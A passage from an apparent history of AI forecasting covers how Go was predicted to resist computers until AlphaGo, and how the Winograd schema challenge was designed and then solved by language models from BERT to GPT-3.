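Kasparov later wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is, and that computer superiority in chess had always been just a matter of time. The 1984 panel had been less certain. Forecasters did at least have measurable trends to extrapolate. Levy (1997) used two of them, positions searched per second and yearly gains in playing strength, when he compared two decades of predictions with the result.

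### Why Go looked a century away

Attention soon moved to Go, an Asian board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and wins by enclosing more territory. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* presented Go as a much harder test and quoted two people who made different claims.

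Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of the game, said it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps even longer. He thought a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months' practice. David Fotland, a Hewlett-Packard engineer who had written one of the strongest programs, said that "brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to "play smart like a person".

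There were good reasons for both kinds of pessimism. A Go player chooses among about 200 moves in an average position, which drastically enlarges the search.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Moves available in an average position | about 35 | about 200 |
| Lines of play 14 single moves deep | about 4 × 10^21 | about 2 × 10^32 |
| Lines left after ideal pruning | about 6 × 10^10 | about 10^16 |
| Time needed at Deep Blue's speed | about five minutes | about a year and a half |

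The search would take a year and a half per move, and its result would still be nearly useless because nobody had a good formula for scoring the positions it reached. In chess, a simple count of pieces is a decent guide. Hans Berliner, a computer chess expert, told The New York Times that at world championship level the loss of a single pawn might decide 99% of games. In Go, a player can lose a large battle at the edge of the board and still win the game elsewhere. Counting territory halfway through doesn't help much either, because one more stone can decide whether a big group lives or dies, and therefore who controls its territory. Strong players judge such positions by eye and have trouble explaining how.

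Fotland had tried to write this judgement down. His program, The Many Faces of Go, contained about 1,100 patterns and some 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. These narrowed its search to five or ten of the 200 moves available. It was among the best Go programs in the world, but a keen beginner could hope to overtake it within months.

Not everyone agreed with Fotland about the method. In 2002 the chess news site ChessBase predicted in *Forget chess* that number-crunching would solve Go before anyone managed to simulate human intuition, because that was what had happened in chess.

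### Scoring positions with random games

The first big advance partly vindicated ChessBase. In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom wrote a program called Crazy Stone, which used a method now known as Monte Carlo tree search. A half-finished game of Go is very hard to score, but a finished one is easy, so the program judges a position by playing the game out to the end thousands of times with more or less random moves and recording who wins. If Black wins 60% of these games, the position is probably good for Black. The simulated play is terrible, but equally so on both sides, so the side with the better position still tends to win more often.

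The tree search decides which moves deserve more of these simulated games. Each round has four steps.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves through the part of the game tree it has already built.
2. When it reaches the edge of that tree, it adds a new position.
3. It plays a quick game from there to the end.
4. It records the result at every position it passed through on the way.

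"Promising" needs a definition, because a program that always picked the move with the best record so far might abandon a good move after a few unlucky games. The best-known rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, picks the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of simulated games that began with move $i$, $w_i$ is how many of them the player won, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose that one move has won 60 games out of 100 and another has won 5 out of 10. With $c=1$, the first scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19. The program therefore tries the second move next, even though its record is worse, because ten games are too few to judge it by. As the numbers grow, the second term shrinks and the program concentrates on the moves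 that really do win. The tree becomes deep where the play is interesting and stays shallow elsewhere.

Programs of this kind improved quickly and reached the level of strong amateurs. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a match without a handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, one of Germany's best amateurs. Crazy Stone won the first game by a point and a half, but Dickhut won the match. *Computer Go* notes that no stronger player had previously agreed to a serious match against a program without a handicap. The programs were still much weaker than professionals. Random games are a poor guide when a group's survival depends on one exact sequence of moves, because a random player will almost never find it.

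### AlphaGo's learned judgement

AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, kept the tree search. Its neural networks learned from examples the judgement that Fotland had tried to write by hand.

One network, the policy network, gave each possible move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move more than half the time. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. With this network, the search could spend nearly all its effort on the few of the 200 moves that looked plausible. A second network, the value network, estimated the probability of winning from a position. DeepMind trained it on millions of positions from AlphaGo's games against itself, each labelled with the winner. This network provided the scoring formula that nobody had been able to write. AlphaGo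 combined its estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, five games to none. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

AlphaGo's policy network picks out a handful of moves at once and a search then checks them, which is quite close to what Dreyfus called zeroing in and counting out. In 1992 he had welcomed neural networks because they learn from examples and don't need anyone to supply the rules. But AlphaGo's networks ran on digital computers, and in 1965 he had thought that this sort of perception would need a different kind of machine.

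### What people expected in March 2016

Even specialists had not expected a professional-level program so soon. In 2014 Coulom guessed that a program might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap, though he said he disliked making predictions. DeepMind described the victory over Fan Hui as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away.

AlphaGo's next opponent was Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest players of his generation and far stronger than Fan. Lee had seen the games against Fan, was not impressed, and expected to win 5–0, or perhaps 4–1. His judgment of those games was fair, but AlphaGo had improved in the five months since. It won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

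These opinions come from a few well-placed people and are not a survey. Still, Coulom had invented the method that the best programs used, and his ten-year forecast was off by about eight years.

### Fotland's method and Hut's date

Fotland was right about the method. Brute-force search of the kind that won at chess never produced a strong Go program, and AlphaGo needed something like a human player's ability to judge a position. ChessBase was also partly right, since AlphaGo calculated an immense amount, both in training and during play. But faster calculation would not have been enough without the new methods.

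Fotland's advice to make a program play like a person has held up less well. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing itself, without human games to imitate, and was stronger than its predecessors. The program needed knowledge of Go, but, as with Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, nobody had to write that knowledge down.

The Times article also suggested that a computer victory at Go would be a sign that AI was truly starting to become as good as the real thing. This was a milder form of Hofstadter's conjecture, which Deep Blue had refuted only weeks earlier. The suggestion overstated what a victory would show, because the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee could only play Go.

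Hut had said only that it "may be" a hundred years, so strictly he wasn't refuted, but it took less than nineteen. Nor did the obstacles described in the article imply a century. To cut a search from a year and a half to five minutes, computers would have to become about 160,000 times faster. That takes a little over 17 doublings, or about 26 years at one doubling every 18 months. This estimate would have been much closer than Hut's, though partly by luck, because faster search alone would have left the scoring problem unsolved. To reach a century, one had to assume that nobody would find a way to score a Go position for several generations, but Coulom found a usable one in nine years.

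## The Winograd schema challenge and why it was expected to hold

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test of something that nearly everybody does without effort. Chess and Go don't fit that description, because most people play them badly or not at all, and nobody thinks those people less intelligent for it. In 2010 he chose the task of working out what a pronoun refers to. He modeled the test on an example that Terry Winograd published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."

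In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Only one word has changed, so the reader's choice must depend on that word and some knowledge of councils and protests. A council's own fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit, but the demonstrators' fear of it seldom is.

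Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* described a program that answered questions and obeyed commands in ordinary English. It analysed the grammar of a sentence, then used context and general information about the world to decide what the sentence meant. Bar-Hillel had already used his box-and-pen example to argue that understanding language requires such information, and had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality machine translation was hopeless. Levesque wanted to make an exam out of sentences that require this information.

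### A replacement for the Turing test

In 2012 Levesque set out the proposal in full in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, written with Leora Morgenstern and Ernest Davis, who later tested translation services with similar sentences. They agreed with Turing that a machine should be judged by its behaviour, but they thought conversation was the wrong behaviour to test. To pass as human in Turing's game, a machine has to lie about its height and its parents, and it can dodge questions. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, convinced some people that they were talking to a psychotherapist, largely by turning their statements into questions. At the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing test, judges had five minutes with each contestant, and the successful programs filled the time with stock jokes and small talk.

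Levesque and his co-authors first considered two other replacements. One was the captcha, in which a person reads distorted digits that computers find difficult. They rejected it because a program trained on an enormous collection of distorted digits might do as well as people without thinking in any sense that Turing had in mind. They did not expect a program trained on an enormous collection of sentences to succeed at their own test in the same way.

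The other candidate was textual entailment, where the machine decides whether one sentence follows from another. If a text reports the recovery of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, it doesn't logically follow that the painting was worth more than $1,000, but most people would say it follows, so a marker would have to decide what "follows" means. A Winograd schema avoids this problem because its question about a pronoun has two possible answers, and ordinary readers agree on which is right.

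### The six conditions

Levesque called a suitable pair of sentences a Winograd schema. Looking back a decade later, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, listed six conditions that a pair has to meet:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. On a natural reading, the pronoun refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
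4. Knowing which words can sensibly go together (linguists call these limits selectional restrictions) is not enough to find the answer.
5. Counting how often words occur together in text is not enough either.
6. Both sentences sound natural and people understand them easily, ideally without noticing that the pronoun is ambiguous.

The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." "It" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so the fourth condition holds, and neither has much association with either word, so the fifth does too. The reader has to know that an object fails to fit in a container when the object is too big or the container is too small. Davis wrote out this seemingly trivial reasoning in formal logic and found it fairly complex, particularly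 the word "too".

"The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", where the alternative to "pregnant" is "carcinogenic", fails the fourth condition. Of the two candidates, only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could get both versions right while ignoring the rest of the sentence.

"The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is a subtler failure. The other version replaces "fast" with "slow", and either vehicle can be fast or slow. But "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text, which reveals the answer and breaks the fifth condition. Levesque and his co-authors fixed the pair by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. For sentences about people, they recommended names picked at random, such as Joan and Susan, because neither name is connected with the word that changes.

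The last condition excluded puzzles by requiring a question that "your Aunt Edna" could answer at once. "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner" is clear enough, because Bill must have won. If "pleased" replaces "jealous", the intended winner is Frank, but Frank might be pleased for Bill.

### One half of each pair

A machine taking the test sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Suppose one program always chooses the last noun before the pronoun, a rule known as recency, and another always chooses the subject of the sentence. On the trophy pair they would do as follows.

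| Rule | "too big" (correct: trophy) | "too small" (correct: suitcase) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest noun | Suitcase, wrong | Suitcase, right |
| Subject of the sentence | Trophy, right | Trophy, wrong |

Each rule is right about one sentence in the pair and wrong about the other, so it has a 50% chance of being right about a sentence drawn at random from the pair. The same holds for any rule that ignores the changed word, however elaborate. Let $s$ stand for everything the two sentences share. The rule's answer is a function $f(s)$, so it is the same for both sentences. The correct answers differ, so $f(s)$ matches exactly one of them, and the draw picks that sentence with probability ½.

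Ordinary text lacks this protection. Levesque and his co-authors cited studies showing that an ambiguous pronoun refers more often to the subject of the preceding sentence than to its object. On pronouns taken from novels, a program that always chose the subject might therefore do better than chance without understanding the text.

However, the random draw does not guard against a rule that uses the changed word. A program that has learned to connect "fast" with "racecar" gets both halves of that pair right. Only the fourth and fifth conditions exclude such rules, and meeting them depended on the judgement of whoever wrote the sentences. When Levesque and his co-authors were unsure about a pair, they compared the number of Google results for different phrases, a measure they called notoriously unreliable.

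### The claim

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described the challenge as far beyond the state of the art in 2012, but they never said that machines would always fail. They gave no date for its solution and hoped that it would encourage research. They claimed that "doing better than guessing requires subjects to figure out what is going on", by which they meant using commonsense knowledge and reasoning with it. They therefore ruled out success only for systems without common sense.

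The challenge's designers considered two claims about what a pass would show. The stronger was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred the weaker claim, that it was very probably "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people", because the stronger one would have required them to defend a philosophical position that Turing had avoided. In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) nevertheless attribute to the designers the argument that only a system capable of full-bodied thinking could pass.

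The designers also thought that statistics from a large body of English text would probably not help much, and they called a good schema "Google-proof". In the pair about Joan thanking Susan for the help she had "given" or "received", the two words occur in very similar contexts, but swapping them changes the answer. For the councillors schema, the designers found it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" would switch the answer in the right direction.

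They were confident for two reasons. First, the words of the sentence don't express the background knowledge that a reader needs. This is correct, but other sentences might express it, a possibility that Bar-Hillel had also missed. Second, they thought the only sensible explanation of how people answer is that we use what we know. This is also reasonable, but it might not apply to machines. Hofstadter had been wrong about chess because he assumed that a machine would have to play the way people do.

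They also had an argument against the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces perfect Chinese answers by following a rule book. Levesque had replied in 2009 that a rule book which worked without any understanding very probably could not fit inside the universe. He was right if the book lists an answer for every possible question. Even a vocabulary of 500 words allows about 10^81 strings of 30 words, more than the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, though most of the strings are nonsense. But a program can be far smaller than such a list and still lack much of what people mean by understanding, and Levesque's reply does not rule out such a program.

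The designers were less strict about method than the phrase "Google-proof" suggests. They thought the most likely route to success was to write knowledge down in a formal language and program the machine to reason with it. If statistical methods turned out to be better at gathering commonsense knowledge, or at learning patterns of pronoun reference, their response was "so be it". But they held that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing resembling reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test. A statistical program that passed would therefore prove them wrong about what a program could learn from text, but it would take a separate test of the program to tell whether they were also wrong about common sense.

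### Three schemas an hour

Levesque's 2011 paper contained eighteen schemas. Davis wrote another 89 in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for about a month. Kocijan and colleagues report that he could reliably produce three an hour, "rarely fewer, almost never more". The linguist Ray Jackendoff suggested four more, and later additions, including twenty by David Bender, brought the published collection to 150 schemas. A stricter version contains 285 separate sentences, but many researchers report results only on the first 273, known as WSC273, to compare them with earlier work.

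The designers had assumed that schemas would be easy to write. They had planned to restrict the vocabulary of a 50-question test to about 500 words and publish the list in advance, and they hoped to write separate sets for physical, social and other kinds of reasoning. But the conditions proved very restrictive. One promising candidate was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative to "foolish". It failed because "foolish mistake" is a much more common association than "foolish book", and Davis and his colleagues could not fix it.

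English also has preferences about pronouns that can override common sense. In a passive version of the councilmen sentence, "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence," readers generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, even though the facts about councils and protests are the same. Similarly, if someone says that the trophy won't go into the suitcase because the trophy has an awkward shape "and it is too small", a listener can hardly take "it" to be the suitcase, although nothing else makes sense. A writer of schemas therefore has to find, by trial and error, two sentences whose grammar leaves both readings open.

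### Why 100 questions were enough

A hundred questions is very few by the standards of machine learning, and some researchers complained about it. For the original purpose it was plenty. Human readers scored around 95%, and the programs of 2011 did little better than 50%. Suppose that a program's true accuracy is 95% and that each answer is independent of the others. The probability that it gets 50 or fewer right out of 100 is

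$$\sum_{k=0}^{50}\binom{100}{k}(0.95)^k(0.05)^{100-k}\approx 7\times 10^{-38}.$$

Kocijan and colleagues put the chance of such a mistake at around 10^-36, though the exact figure is smaller. The opposite mistake is also very unlikely, since a program that guesses has a chance of about 6 × 10^-23 of getting 95 or more right.

At 50% accuracy, the standard error on 100 questions is five percentage points, so a score of 55% is weak evidence that a program does better than chance. Trichelair and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that even on the longer set of 273 sentences, the best of ten programs that guess at random has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%.

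They also complained that the challenge had no training examples. Davis and his colleagues had left these out on purpose, because they saw no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas. They wanted to test programs whose developers claimed they could handle pronouns in general.

### The 2016 competition

In July 2014 the speech technology company Nuance Communications announced that it would sponsor a competition, with a prize of $25,000 for a program that matched human performance. Charles Ortiz, who ran Nuance's laboratory for AI and language, explained the plan with Morgenstern and Davis in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Good schemas were too scarce to use on programs with no chance of passing, so the first round would consist of pronoun problems that the organisers found in books and newspapers or sometimes wrote themselves.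 Only programs that scored at least 90% would go on to real schemas. The organisers thought that a program good enough to reach the second round would have a good chance of passing it.

The challenge's proponents expected a winning program to be useful beyond the test. They thought its technology could help translation programs choose the right gender for French pronouns, and that a system with the necessary knowledge should be able to support planning, diagnosis and the understanding of stories. They assumed that a program would need common sense to pass, and also that this common sense would be usable for other tasks.

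The organisers first tested 108 pronoun problems and 89 schemas on 21 people, mostly computer science students at New York University (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*). 91% of their answers were the intended ones. Three schema halves were so badly designed that fewer than half of the nine people who read each one chose the intended answer. For the first round, the organisers then picked 60 pronoun problems, each of which at least 16 of 19 people had answered as intended.

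One problem came from a children's book: "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." The final "it" could refer to the donkey, the wart or the leg. Because some problems, like this one, had three or more possible answers, random guessing would average about 44% rather than 50%.

The competition took place in New York in July 2016, at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Four teams entered six programs. Unexpected punctuation in the input files caused problems for the three programs from Quan Liu's team, so the organisers also scored those on corrected files. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, gives both sets of results.

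| Entrant | Original score | Score on corrected files |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dhondt | 45% | |
| Denis Robert | 32% | |
| Nicos Isaak | 48% | |
| Quan Liu, first program | 47% | 48% |
| Quan Liu, second program | 48% | 58% |
| Quan Liu, third program | 45% | 58% |

The best score was therefore 58%, or 35 out of 60, well short of 90%. Nobody qualified for the second round, so the organisers never used the schemas they had prepared for it. A program that guesses would get 35 or more right about 2% of the time, so with six programs in the competition, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is roughly one in ten. Liu's programs used neural networks and may have learned something useful, but the result is weak evidence that they did. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, which didn't help with new ones.

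The programs of 2016 did not get near the threshold, even though the first round was less well protected against shortcuts than the second would have been. Its problems had no twin sentences, so a program might have gained from cues in word order or sentence structure, although the organisers had tried to avoid such problems.

Ortiz said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that he didn't think anybody would pass at the next competition, planned for February 2018. He also said that a convincing winner would have "demonstrated a significant amount of commonsense knowledge". The competition never took place, and Nuance later withdrew its sponsorship and the prize. By the end of 2019, a language model had scored 90% on WSC273.

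### Five early warnings

Several researchers had doubted this from the start. One was Douglas Hofstadter, whose conjecture about chess Deep Blue had already refuted. On 5 February 2011, weeks before Levesque presented his proposal at a symposium at Stanford, Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would produce "a whole host of new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence, but called it one type of example among thousands. He thought a prize would attract clever engineers to this narrow problem and nobody to the general one, which was too daunting.

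In April 2011, Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, told Morgenstern that the Winograd schema challenge was very likely the kind of problem a smart graduate student could solve, given the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student at Oxford when he built what he and his co-authors describe as the first system to do much better than chance.

After Morgenstern presented the proposal at a conference in 2012, the AI researcher Craig Boutilier said that challenges tend to get solved sooner or later. He asked whether solving this one would be enough to convince her and her co-authors that a system was intelligent. If not, the test could not settle the question they wanted it to settle. At a workshop in 2015, Dan Weld argued that any narrow test leads researchers to find ways of beating it without making real progress in the field.

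Kocijan and colleagues, who include three of the challenge's developers, concluded that all of these critics were right. Apart from Hofstadter's email, they compiled their list in retrospect, largely from the developers' memories, and people remember a warning better when it comes true. Hofstadter's email, however, is dated and specific about what would happen, unlike most successful predictions.

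Ortiz was the only one of the five to suggest a remedy. In 2013, before he helped organise the competition, he and several other researchers proposed that programs should have to explain each choice of referent. A program that had picked the suitcase through an accident of word statistics would presumably struggle to say why. The developers decided against the proposal because they had no clear way to mark the explanations. They would have needed human judges, and they had chosen Winograd schemas partly to avoid using them.

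## How language models came to solve Winograd schemas

The first programs for Winograd schemas used the approach that the challenge's designers thought most promising, which was to write knowledge down and have a machine reason with it. Most analysed the sentence to find its key words and the relations between them, looked for relevant facts in a knowledge base or on the web, and then combined those facts with the analysis by logic or some other procedure.

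Reasoning about the schemas turned out to be easier than preparing the sentences for a program to reason about. In their history of the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues describe a reasoning program by Arpit Sharma that solved 84.2% of 285 schema sentences when a person prepared the sentences and supplied the background facts. When an automatic parser prepared them, the same program solved fewer than half. The two versions of a schema differ by only a word or two, so a parser that misreads one word can easily cause a wrong answer.

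These programs also did badly on new sentences. An earlier one from Sharma's group scored 69% on a selected set of schemas and no better than chance on another set. In 2018 a program by Ali Emami and colleagues was the first to beat guessing on all of WSC273, the standard set of 273 sentences. It turned each sentence into web searches and checked the results for evidence about each candidate. It got 156 sentences right (57.1%), a score that random guessing would reach about once in a hundred tries.

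Early neural networks had a different weakness. *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and used knowledge bases to improve the lists. Quan Liu, the first author, had achieved the best score in the 2016 competition. The new system got 52.8% on WSC273 (144 sentences), where guessing averages 136 or 137. Similarity between words helps little here, because "big" and "small" appear in much the same contexts, yet exchanging them reverses the answer. The few words around the pronoun ("because it is too big") don't help either, since they leave out what failed to fit in what.

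### Replacing the pronoun

In June 2018, Trinh and Le, two researchers at Google, presented a much simpler method in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*. It used no knowledge base or hand-written rules, whereas one earlier system had needed nearly 70,000 handmade features. The method has three steps.

1. Replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn. In the trophy example, this gives one sentence that ends "because the trophy is too big" and another that ends "because the suitcase is too big".
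2. Use a language model to work out how probable each sentence is.
3. Choose the candidate that makes the more probable sentence.

A language model gives each word a probability that depends on the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. Let the sentence be $w_1,\dots,w_n$, with the pronoun in position $k$, and let $c$ be a candidate. The score for the full sentence is

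$$\text{full}(c)=P(w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},c,w_{k+1},\dots,w_n).$$

Trinh and Le also tried a partial score, which covers only the words after the pronoun:

$$\text{partial}(c)=P(w_{k+1},\dots,w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},c).$$

The partial score usually worked better. To see why, split the full score into three factors:

$$\text{full}(c)=P(w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})\times P(c\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})\times \text{partial}(c).$$

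The first factor is the same for both candidates, so it can't affect the choice. The second is the probability of the candidate before the model has reached "big" or "small", so it is identical in the two halves of the schema and can't help tell them apart. The partial score leaves out this second factor.

Here is the trophy example with made-up numbers. The full scores omit the first factor.

| | "the trophy" | "the suitcase" |
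|---|---|---|
| Probability of the candidate after "because" | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Partial score, "is too big" | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Partial score, "is too small" | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Full score, "is too big" | 0.00004 | 0.00006 |
| Full score, "is too small" | 0.00001 | 0.00018 |

The partial score correctly picks the trophy for "big" and the suitcase for "small". The full score picks the suitcase both times, because this imaginary model gave "the suitcase" a higher probability than "the trophy" after "because", and the probabilities of the later words didn't outweigh that difference.

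One of Trinh and Le's models, trained on out-of-copyright books, scored 53.8% on WSC273 by the full method and 56.4% by the partial one. Combining ten models trained on different texts raised the score to 61.5%. Trinh and Le then collected nearly a million web documents whose wording overlapped most with the test questions. The best-matching document includes a scene from *Black Beauty* in which a boy thrashes a pony for refusing to jump a gate. Adding four models trained on this collection raised the score to 63.7%, or 174 of the 273 sentences.

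A guesser would almost never do that well. Trinh and Le chose some of their training text with the test in mind, though they didn't use the answers. They also checked which words decided each choice by taking the ratio of each word's probability with the right candidate filled in to its probability with the wrong one. In 97 of 133 questions, the word that differs between the two halves of the schema was among the two words with the highest ratio. So the models often relied on the right word, even though their overall accuracy was still poor.

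In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2, a larger language model trained on more text, reached 70.7% with the same partial scoring.

### Training on pronouns

None of these language models had special training in pronouns. In May 2019, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues gave BERT such training in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. BERT is a language model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. The researchers hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities BERT gave to the two candidates.

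They used two collections for fine-tuning. One was a set of 1,322 easier pronoun problems that undergraduates had written for an earlier project, from which they removed six that also appeared in WSC273. The other was a set of 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia in which the same noun occurs twice. A program hid the second occurrence and offered other nouns from the sentence as wrong answers. In a sample of 200 of these sentences, 8.5% had no clear answer and 45.5% were very easy.

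During fine-tuning, the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty. If $c_1$ is the right candidate for sentence $s$ and $c_2$ the wrong one, the penalty is

$$L=-\log P(c_1\mid s)+\alpha\max\bigl(0,\ \log P(c_2\mid s)-\log P(c_1\mid s)+\beta\bigr).$$

The first term shrinks as the right candidate becomes more probable. The second disappears once the right candidate beats the wrong one by a margin. Kocijan's team set $\beta$ to 0.2, so the right candidate had to be about 22% more probable than the wrong one, and $\alpha$ to 20, which heavily penalizes a shortfall.

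Fine-tuning raised BERT's score on WSC273 from 61.9% to 72.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from the students' problems, which alone raised the score to 71.4%. The 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences alone left it unchanged. Training on both sentences of a twin pair also seems to have helped. When the team used only half of the students' problems, BERT scored 70.3% if they kept pairs together and 66.3% if they took one sentence from each pair.

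This was training specifically for the test, which the challenge's designers had tried to prevent by supplying no training examples. But the students had written their problems by 2012, and about a thousand of those problems were enough for the training.

### The WNLI test

The same team also helped solve a related test called WNLI, one of nine language tests in the popular GLUE collection. WNLI consists of Winograd schemas rewritten as true-or-false questions. For example, the program is given the sentence about the councilmen who feared violence, followed by "The demonstrators feared violence", and must determine whether the second follows from the first. A program that always gave the more common answer would be right 65.1% of the time, and no system had beaten that score.

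Kocijan and his co-authors turned the questions back into pronoun problems. Their program matched the second sentence against the first to find the pronoun and the proposed candidate, then collected the other nouns as alternatives. It answered "true" if BERT gave the proposed candidate a higher probability than every alternative. The fine-tuned model scored 74.7%.

Within weeks, other teams had reached 89.0%. Kocijan and colleagues date this to June 2019 and credit RoBERTa, a version of BERT from Facebook. But *RoBERTa* (2019) came out in July, and its list of the leading scores on 25 July has a Microsoft system at 89.0% too, so the June result may have been Microsoft's. A third system, XLNet, was at 90.4%. RoBERTa kept BERT's basic design but was trained for longer, on about ten times as much text. For WNLI, its makers borrowed the idea of training the model to score the right candidate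 higher than the wrong ones by a margin.

*A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft system that combined a language model with a measure of similarity in meaning. The system scored 89% on WNLI but 75.1% on the original Winograd schema challenge.

### WinoGrande

By then some researchers suspected that the tests were too easy. In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) at the Allen Institute for AI set out to build a larger and harder one. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences. Untrained writers tend to repeat the same few ideas, so each worker had to use a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. The two sentences in each pair had to share at least 70% of their words.

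The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most of the three chose the intended answer, agreed that it was unambiguous, and could not answer the question from the words near the pronoun alone. About 53,000 passed.

The next step was to remove questions with hidden clues that people might not notice. The filter, called AfLite, worked as follows.

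1. Sakaguchi's team fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and used the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these lists, and had each classifier predict the answers to the rest.
3. For each question, they worked out how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right.
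4. They removed up to 500 questions that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time, taking the easiest first, then repeated the process until fewer than 500 qualified.

The classifiers could only add up weighted numbers, so if they kept getting a question right, it probably contained a pattern that gave away the answer. The filter removed a question about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A program can answer it by matching the pleasant word "exciting" with the pleasant word "loved", without using the rest of the sentence. The filter kept a question about who had less time to get ready for school, Robert, who woke at nine, or Samuel, who woke at six.

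Filtering left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 became the final test. The commonly cited total of 44,000 questions includes about 31,000 that the filter removed and Sakaguchi's team released as extra training material.

People got 94.0% on the final test, based on the majority answer of three workers. RoBERTa got 79.1% after fine-tuning on all 40,938 training questions, BERT got 64.9%, and Trinh and Le's combined language models got 50.9%. RoBERTa's accuracy rose with the number of training questions, from 58.6% with 640 to 74.7% with about 10,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that models at the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people.

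Kocijan and colleagues found that the filter had missed questions that contain their own answers, such as one about square tablecloths that won't cover round tables "because the tablecloths were square". The filter also often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi's team reported that about a third of the questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues recounted and found 56%. Clues in the wording that twins share can't distinguish their answers, but they can help a model answer a question whose twin is missing.

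In November 2019 Sakaguchi's team reported that RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande, scored 90.1% on the older test, WSC273. It got 246 sentences right, the minimum needed to reach 90%. The program still compared two completed sentences, as *Does the Objective Matter?* (2020) explains, but it had learned from examples which to prefer. When fine-tuned on the students' problems instead, RoBERTa scored 83.1% and BERT 71.4%. The training methods weren't identical, but a rough estimate is that the better language model added about twelve points and the better training examples another seven.

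WinoGrande gave programs an enormous training collection, the kind that had led the challenge's designers to reject captchas as a test. Its makers warned that the high scores might be partly due to flaws in the older tests. Whether the scores also reflect understanding is a separate question.

### GPT-3 and the end of the gap

The case for special training weakened six months later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored 88.3% on WSC273 with partial scoring, no fine-tuning and no examples. With one solved example before each question, it scored 89.7%, answering one fewer question correctly than RoBERTa. OpenAI found some of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, but they seemed to have only a small effect on the score.

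The designers had doubted that statistics from English text would help much. GPT-3's score is stronger evidence against that view than RoBERTa's, because GPT-3 learned from little else. GPT-3 scored lower on WinoGrande, with 70.2% when given no examples and 77.7% when given several.

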